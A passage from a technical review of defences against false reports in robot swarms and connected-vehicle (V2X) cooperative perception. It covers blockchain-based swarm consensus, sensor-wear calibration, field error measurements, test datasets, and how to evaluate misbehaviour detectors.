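False robots can also exploit the rule, because anyone in the swarm can read it in the contract. Zakir and colleagues simulated evasive robots that report 9 points below the current shared estimate, which always passes. If a share s of the accepted reports comes from such robots and the rest are exactly 25%, the estimate settles at

$$25 - \frac{9s}{1-s}.$$

This is 20.5% when a third of the robots are evasive and 16% when half are. Once more than about 53% are evasive, honest reports fall outside the 10-point band and the estimate declines to zero.

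### Swarm Oracle

*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a quorum instead of a fixed band. A blockchain oracle supplies a blockchain with facts about the outside world. Twelve physical robots drove around an arena with a red, a green and a blue panel, and only the red one carried a tag marking it as valuable. The robots had to agree on the colour of the valuable panel, using cheap cameras that each saw colours slightly differently.

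Pacheco and colleagues decided against W-MSR and similar methods because a sparse swarm can split into separate groups, which attackers can target. These methods also leave small differences between the robots' final values, but a ledger needs one exact result.

The contract groups reports of similar colours into proposals. With each report, a robot stakes a fixed share of its tokens and votes on whether the panel is valuable. Once the stakes reach two-thirds of what the whole swarm could stake, the contract decides by weighted majority. Robots that voted with the majority receive the other side's stakes and newly issued tokens, so robots that stay silent also lose influence. A robot with a poor record can still take part and recover.

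If all 12 robots have equal tokens and four are attackers, a decision takes eight reports. The eight honest robots can still reach a decision if the attackers stay silent. If the attackers vote falsely, they can at most tie four to four, but one error by an honest robot then gives them a majority. The general 3f + 1 bound for agreement would require 13 robots to withstand four bad ones, so the test left no margin.

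In 200 physical runs totalling over 22 hours, the swarm rejected every proposal that the attackers started. One or two attackers increased the time to agreement by less than half, but three or four increased it much more. Some attackers sent false votes, some stayed silent and some did both. Others blocked the view of the red panel by parking in front of it, which no rule for combining messages can prevent, and switched on blue lights to confuse the cameras. These robots lost tokens more slowly than those that combined false votes with silence, although they caused similar delays.

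Pacheco and colleagues then simulated 400 longer runs with four attackers. In five of them, the attackers won and ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. The paper leaves these runs out of its graphs, on the grounds that they are beyond what the system was designed for. In the others, the attackers lost influence, and the average time to agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 after about five agreements. Like the 10-point rule, the token system strengthens whichever side wins the early rounds.

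### Letting strangers join

Zakir and colleagues also tested a swarm that new robots could join during a run. They replaced the public threshold with a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a set of voting rules that a smart contract enforces:

1. About every eight minutes, each robot looks for suspects among the recent estimates. If three or more robots report nearly the same number, it suspects collusion. Otherwise it suspects robots whose estimates are unusually far from the average.
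2. If at least half of the swarm asks for a vote, and at least five robots do, the contract opens one.
3. The contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the submitted lists and has at least five votes against it.
4. A newcomer can vote only after sending a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten in the tests.

False robots could vote too, and they named the honest robots closest to the average. The simulated swarms started with 12 robots on a floor that was 25% white. The white tiles were clustered, which made the honest robots' estimates vary more. Some false robots always reported 0%, and others were the evasive kind.

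In the hardest test, all 12 original robots were honest and every newcomer was false. False robots arrived at set times, and two more joined for each robot the swarm removed. When newcomers could vote after sending one estimate, false robots voted out the original robots and at times made up the entire swarm. Only the original robots could add blocks, so the ledger could then stall. When newcomers had to send ten estimates before voting, the share of false robots still peaked at 80% but ended below 33%. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding false robots.

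Requiring ten estimates gives the honest robots more time to remove evasive robots, but it doesn't keep them out, because their estimates look valid. When the swarm started with four evasive robots among 12 and half of the newcomers were false, the false share stayed at about a third and the error stayed within 5 percentage points. The formula above gives an error of 4.5 points for that share.

The swarm also removed many honest robots. The collusion check looks for estimates within 7 points of the swarm's average, and accurate estimates tend to be that close. Honest robots therefore look more like colluders as they converge on the right answer.

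Physical robots were tested in only four runs, one for each combination of false behaviour and voting requirement. Each run started with eight robots, and the numbers of robots changed much as they did in the simulations. None of the DAO experiments began with half of the robots false, the condition under which the 10-point rule failed.

### When every sensor is getting worse

The liars in these experiments disagree with a mostly accurate swarm, but worn sensors can make every robot wrong in the same direction. If 75% of the tiles are black and each robot reads a tile correctly 80% of the time, each robot sees black on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of its readings and reports 35% white instead of 25%. The whole swarm can agree on 35%, and neither an outlier rule nor a quorum will reveal the error. If only one robot had a worn sensor and read 70% of tiles correctly, it would report 40% white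 and the 10-point rule would flag it as a liar.

A robot that knows its accuracy b can correct for it. If it sees black in a share y of its readings, the best estimate of the black share is

$$x = \frac{y + b - 1}{2b - 1}.$$

With y = 0.65 and b = 0.8, this gives the correct 0.75. But a robot whose sensor is wearing out doesn't know b, and a perfect sensor on a floor that is 65% black would give the same readings.

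*BayesCPF*, by Chin and Pinciroli (2025), resolves this by giving each robot an assumed starting accuracy and an expected rate of decline. The robot estimates the black share from its own readings and its neighbours' estimates, uses the result to update its estimate of its own accuracy, and repeats. It makes this update with an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the accuracy from the expected decline and then corrects the prediction with new readings.

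In simulations with 15 robots, every sensor's accuracy fell until its readings were no better than a coin flip. As accuracy fell, robots that started with a correct value for their own accuracy estimated the black share about as well as robots that always knew their true accuracy. Assuming a decline 50% too fast or too slow made little difference, but a starting value that was wrong by 0.2 noticeably increased the error. Once the readings were random, the method failed, as any method must. It did much better when the accuracy stopped falling at 70%. Chin and Pinciroli also used six physical robots, but software flipped the robots' readings at random to imitate wear.

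BayesCPF assumes that every robot is honest. Each robot states how confident it is in its estimate, and its neighbours weight the estimate accordingly, so a liar could gain influence by claiming enormous confidence.

*Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2024) presents a companion method in which a robot corrects its assumed accuracy when its estimate differs from its neighbours'. In early trials, constant correction introduced errors in accurate robots, and these errors spread until the swarm settled on a wrong estimate. Chin and Pinciroli added a statistical test so that a robot corrects itself only when the difference is large, but the method still performed poorly when every robot started with a wrong assumption. Liars could exploit this correction, since an honest robot surrounded by them would recalibrate a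 working sensor to match their false reports.

### From swarms to roads

Some of these lessons apply to cars. An attacker that knows a threshold can keep its reports just inside it, and plausibility checks on V2X messages have the same problem. Any method that judges new reports against earlier accepted ones depends on the first reports being correct, as PRBI does with its first frame. A waiting period before newcomers can vote would make sense for cars that rate one another.

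Swarm Oracle, at the speed measured in its tests, is too slow for driving decisions. A new block took 5.5 seconds on average to reach a robot, and the approaching car at the left turn covers 83 metres in that time. Car radios reach much further than the robots' 15 centimetres, so blocks would spread faster, but a decision would still have to wait for reports from holders of two-thirds of the tokens. The robots also stayed in one arena for the whole run, whereas cars may be in range of each other for only a few seconds. Cars already have certificate authorities to control identities, so a ledger that the vehicles maintain themselves is more useful where the owners share no authority.

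The robots also all measure the same fixed quantity, the share of white tiles. Every robot can check it anywhere on the floor, so every honest robot provides evidence against a false report. At the left turn, only A and B can see the hidden lane, and whether it is clear can change within seconds. An error of 2 percentage points in the share of white tiles is harmless, but missing a car can be fatal.

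Rare events create a further problem for rules that reject outliers. Suppose cars applied the 10-point rule to the probability that the hidden lane is occupied, which is usually 1%. If A saw the approaching car and reported 100%, the contract would reject the warning and A would lose its deposit.

The swarm methods fit better where many cars pass the same place and a delay of several minutes does no harm. Pacheco and colleagues suggest using them to monitor traffic conditions, and they would also suit lane closures and damaged stretches of road.

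## Testing a defence before relying on it

The swarm experiments had a known right answer, the share of white tiles. On a road, a tester first has to measure how far honest reports stray from the truth. A defence with a threshold below that error flags honest cars, and one with a threshold far above it misses small lies.

### How wrong honest cars are

Bauder, Festag and colleagues (2024), in *Data accuracy in Vehicle-to-X cooperative awareness messages*, measured the errors in the position and motion data that three Volkswagen models broadcast about themselves. They drove the cars on a test site in Ingolstadt and on a nearby motorway, and compared each message with measurements from a reference system accurate to about a centimetre. The table gives the median errors, averaged over the three models.

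| Driving | Position along the direction of travel | Position sideways | Speed | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.64 m | 1.02 m | – | 0.26° |
| Constant speed | 2.03 m | 0.29 m | 0.3 km/h | 0.10° |
| Full braking | 2.35 m | 1.12 m | 8.9 km/h | 0.04° |
| Curves | 0.54 m | 1.05 m | 0.3 km/h | 1.94° |

European standards require positions to be accurate within 2 metres for warnings of collisions at intersections and within 1 metre for collisions ahead. At constant speed, the typical error along the direction of travel exceeds both limits. The tests were done in dry weather with good satellite reception, so errors between tall buildings may be larger. The newest model was usually the most accurate. Under full braking, its reported speed was off by 4 km/h, compared with 17 km/h for the oldest.

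The typical heading error in curves would misplace an object that a car reports 50 metres away by 1.7 metres. In the tightest, fastest curves the median heading error reached 6 to 9 degrees, yet the cars overstated their accuracy there. They sent no accuracy figures for position or speed. Marzullo's intervals and averages weighted by stated precision both depend on such figures being right.

Tests of defences often assume much smaller errors than those of the production cars. Zhang and colleagues tested CAD, their map-comparing detector, with position errors of up to 0.2 metres and heading errors of up to 0.2 degrees. Its detection rate fell by 3.1 percentage points and its false-positive rate rose by 0.2. The production cars' typical position error at constant speed was ten times the 0.2-metre limit in that test. Redmill and Srinivasan's checks can start to flag a car when its position is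 off by little more than 0.4 metres, so they might permanently exclude an honest production car.

Messages also arrive less often than many simulations assume. A European car sends a new position message when it has moved 4 metres, turned 4 degrees or changed speed by 0.5 metres per second, and at least once a second. It checks these conditions every 100 milliseconds. So the approaching car at the left turn, travelling steadily at 15 metres per second, would send about one message every 300 milliseconds. A rule that needs five messages would take about 1.5 seconds.

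Designers can use messages recorded in field tests to set thresholds based on real errors. Andrade Salazar, McDaniel and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Based Misbehavior Detection System for V2X Communications*, used 22.5 million messages from four such tests. Their system runs plausibility checks, such as comparing a car's stated speed with its successive positions. It detected about 85% to 95% of the simulated attacks added to the real messages. A tester should also run a defence on the unaltered messages, because almost every alarm it raises on them is likely to be about an honest car.

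### Choosing test data

Simulated driving scenes offer the most reporters. *SimBEV2X* (2026) notes that OPV2V and V2X-Sim both come from the CARLA simulator, and OPV2V has up to seven connected cars in a scene. A comparison in *UrbanIng-V2X* (Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues, 2025) shows that recordings from real roads have fewer.

| Dataset | Where recorded | Agents in a scene | LiDAR frames | Labelled boxes |
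|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real | Ohio | 2 cars | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| DAIR-V2X | 28 intersections in Beijing | 1 car, roadside sensors | 39,000 | 464,000 |
| V2X-Real | 1 intersection | 2 cars, 2 roadside units | 33,000 | 1.2 million |
| UrbanIng-V2X | 3 intersections in Ingolstadt | 2 cars, up to 3 sensor poles | 27,200 | 712,000 |

In V2V4Real, the receiver has only one reporter. If that reporter lies about a place the receiver can't see, no honest car can contradict it, so the dataset can't be used to test defences that rely on a third observer. UrbanIng-V2X gives the receiver up to four reporters, but even if all four can see the place, a majority vote can withstand only one liar. *CoInfra* (2025) has eight roadside units, enough for a majority vote to withstand three liars at any spot all eight can see. Tests with several hostile cars among many therefore still depend on simulation.

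Real recordings can also be unrealistically clean. The cars in UrbanIng-V2X had synchronised clocks and used correction signals that gave positions accurate to 1 centimetre at best. Differences in sweep timing still leave an error, which Chandra Sekaran and colleagues put at up to 0.7 metres for a car travelling at 50 km/h. A tester should add errors like those of the production cars before running a defence on such data.

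The number of frames exaggerates how much evidence a dataset contains. UrbanIng-V2X consists of 34 recordings of 20 seconds each, and neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Suppose that a defence raises no false alarm in any of the 34, and treat the recordings as independent. The highest false-alarm rate per recording that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/34} \approx 8.4\%.$$

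Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 recordings without a false alarm.

Chandra Sekaran and colleagues warn that models trained and tested at similar intersections can score misleadingly well. A defence that learns from examples, such as CP-Guard+ or GCP, therefore needs to be tested at intersections that are not in its training data. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo et al., 2025) extends the available data by inserting three-dimensional car models into real recordings, which creates new arrangements of traffic but adds no new reporters.

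For messages without sensor data, *MisbehaviorX* provides about a million honest messages from 475 simulated cars in Boston, plus recordings of 68 kinds of attack. It can show which kinds of lie a defence misses. But a quarter of the cars in the attack runs are hostile and lie in every message, so it is of little use for testing a defence against rare attacks or attackers who alternate between lying and telling the truth.

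### Choosing attackers

The tester should first confirm that each attack works when there is no defence. If an attack often fails by itself, a low detection rate may reflect the weak attack rather than the defence. Tao and colleagues call the share of attempts that mislead an undefended receiver the attack success rate, and the share that a defence catches and neutralises the defence success rate. When Liu and colleagues tested SABER, a standard attack on shared features created the intended ghost in 32% of attempts, and SABER flagged 56% of the attackers. A stronger attack created the ghost in 81% of attempts, and SABER flagged 88% of the attackers. The detection rate was lower for the weaker attack partly because a failed attempt leaves fewer contradictions to find.

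An attack that greatly reduces average precision can be too easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues reproduced an earlier attack that added about 56 false boxes to every frame and reduced average precision to nearly 1%. CAD flagged every attacked frame. The attack also changed the detections at a chosen location only 14% to 22% of the time, so it would be a poor way to hide a particular car. Tests need to include attackers who lie about a single object, since ROBOSAC missed most of them.

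Tests also need attackers who know the defence. After a modest adjustment to Zhang and colleagues' attack on raw data, CARLO, the point-cloud check, caught 63.8% of errors, down from 77.7%, and its false-positive rate rose from 3.9% to 14.7%. The attack's success rate fell by only 5.6%. A tester should let the attacker keep adjusting until its success stops improving, because a defence can be designed around a single fixed attack.

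Some tests should include several attackers who coordinate. Adding a second attacker lowered CAD's detection rate by about 5 percentage points, mainly because fewer honest cars were left to cover the scene. LUCIA did far worse with two attackers than with one. Other tests should contain no liar, only an honest car that misses an object the others can see, because TrustFlip showed that several defences would treat that car as a liar.

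### Choosing measures

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) judges a defence by how well it rejects hostile reporters, how much useful information it keeps from honest ones, and how far perception recovers afterwards. A defence can reject most hostile reporters by rejecting almost everyone. The comparison should therefore include the receiver's score when it ignores every report and uses only its own sensors.

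False positives need measuring when nobody is attacking, because cars spend nearly all their time in that condition. In Liu and colleagues' tests, LUCIA flagged 3.3% of honest reporters at the end of one kind of attack, but 27.5% before the attack began. The attacker's altered features were so unusual that the honest cars probably looked alike by comparison. MATE flagged about 23% of honest reporters before the attacks on shared object lists, and SABER flagged at most 1.5%. These rates depend on the thresholds that Liu and colleagues chose, but a test with only attacked scenes would have missed LUCIA's high false-positive rate before the attack.

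A tester also has to state what each rate applies to. CAD's false-positive rate applies to detections in a scene, MATE's to reporters, and MADE's limit to one sender in one frame.

How quickly a defence responds matters as much as whether it responds. A tester should report separately how soon the receiver stops acting on a false report and how soon the system excludes the reporter.

Driving outcomes, such as hard braking and collisions, show whether an error mattered. Zhang and colleagues made simulated cars brake needlessly with half-metre shifts that barely affect average precision. But a simulated car can also brake or crash because its planning software is poor. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) starts with 32 simulated routes and keeps only those that the car drives without violations when its perception is perfect, so any failure on the remaining routes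 comes from perception.

A tester can drive each route four times, with and without an attack, and with the defence on and off in each case. Comparing the two runs under attack shows how many crashes the defence prevents. Comparing the two runs without an attack shows how often the defence causes hard braking or discards a warning about a real car.

### Why most alarms can be false

Take CAD's headline figures, a detection rate of 91.5% and a false-positive rate of 3%, and suppose that one case in 10,000 is an attack. The attack rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. Among 10,000 cases, the detector raises on average 0.9 true alarms and 300 false ones. The probability that an alarm is true is

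$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.915}{0.0001 \times 0.915 + 0.9999 \times 0.03} \approx 0.003,$$

or about three in every 1,000. In a test set where a quarter of the cases are attacks, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

For the same reason, accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate here.

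A receiver can wait for several alarms before it acts, for example at least four in five frames. If errors in different frames are independent, an attack sets off at least four alarms in 94% of cases, and an honest scene does so about four times in a million, so 96% of the cases that meet this rule are real attacks.

But a misaligned LiDAR, an inaccurate position or a badly placed building can cause the same false alarm in every frame. The last column of the table shows the effect if a tenth of the false alarms are of this kind, so that 0.3% of all honest cases set off an alarm every time.

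| Alarms required | Attacks detected | Alarms that are true, if errors are independent | Alarms that are true, if 0.3% of honest cases always set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame out of 1 | 91.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 out of 5 | 99.5% | 28% | 3.0% |
| 4 out of 5 | 93.9% | 96% | 3.0% |
| 5 out of 5 | 64.1% | 99.96% | 2.1% |

Waiting longer can't remove persistent false alarms. Under these assumptions, most alarms are real attacks only if persistent errors are rarer than attacks, and a stricter rule makes matters worse because it misses more attacks. The detection figures are also optimistic, because some missed attacks persist. If CAD misses an attack because no honest car can see the spot, it will probably miss it in the next frame too.

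Evidence from a different source helps more than another frame from the same one, because a second honest car at another angle, or a roadside unit, is unlikely to share the first car's misalignment. Even a confirmed error may come from a fault, which is a reason to inspect the car rather than treat its owner as an attacker.

An alarm with a 3% chance of being true may justify easing off the accelerator, as with the unconfirmed pedestrian, but not revoking a car's certificates. Waiting for more evidence also uses up warning time. CAD gave an average of 1.5 seconds' warning in the Mcity recordings. Five LiDAR sweeps take half a second of that, and five position messages from the approaching car would take all of it.

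### Evidence outside simulation

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System* (2026) summarises the first year of a study for a research centre at the University of Michigan. Part of the study tested a roadside system that looks for abnormal driving, using 278 pairs of real vehicle trajectories from Ann Arbor. Running live, the system was 96% accurate for attacks that interfere with timing and gave an average of 1.4 seconds' warning. For attacks on V2X communication it was 92.86% accurate, which matches 13 out of 14 or 26 out of 28, so the test may have been small. The summary gives no false-positive rate, so readers can't work out what share of alarms would be true on a real road.

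The same study improved object detection when the network lost up to 80% of its data packets, but this is evidence about unreliable radio links, not lying reporters. A companion summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrate Reconstruction Networks and Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), recommends using roadside sensors as an independent check on vehicles' behaviour and allowing for lost messages, position errors and delays in the design.

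The French research institute IRT SystemX worked with Renault Ampere, Eviden and Trialog on software that checks whether V2X data are plausible and consistent. Its *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) reports tests of the software in a vehicle, under simulated attacks and in real road conditions, and calls the demonstration the first of its kind. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it shows that the software runs in a car but not how well it works.

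Few cars on the road can use such defences yet. Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*, report that only a small number of production vehicles send even basic messages about their own position and motion. The Volkswagens that Bauder and colleagues tested in 2022 sent these messages and event warnings, but not lists of other road users. Their messages would therefore not include the hidden car at the left turn, which would need its own V2X radio to report its position.

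The attacks studied by Zhang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues took place in simulators, on recordings or on closed roads. They show what a hostile reporter could do, but not how often real attacks happen, so they can't replace the assumed rate of one in 10,000. We couldn't infer the rate from a lack of reported incidents either, because so few cars now share what they see that attackers have little to gain from lying to them.
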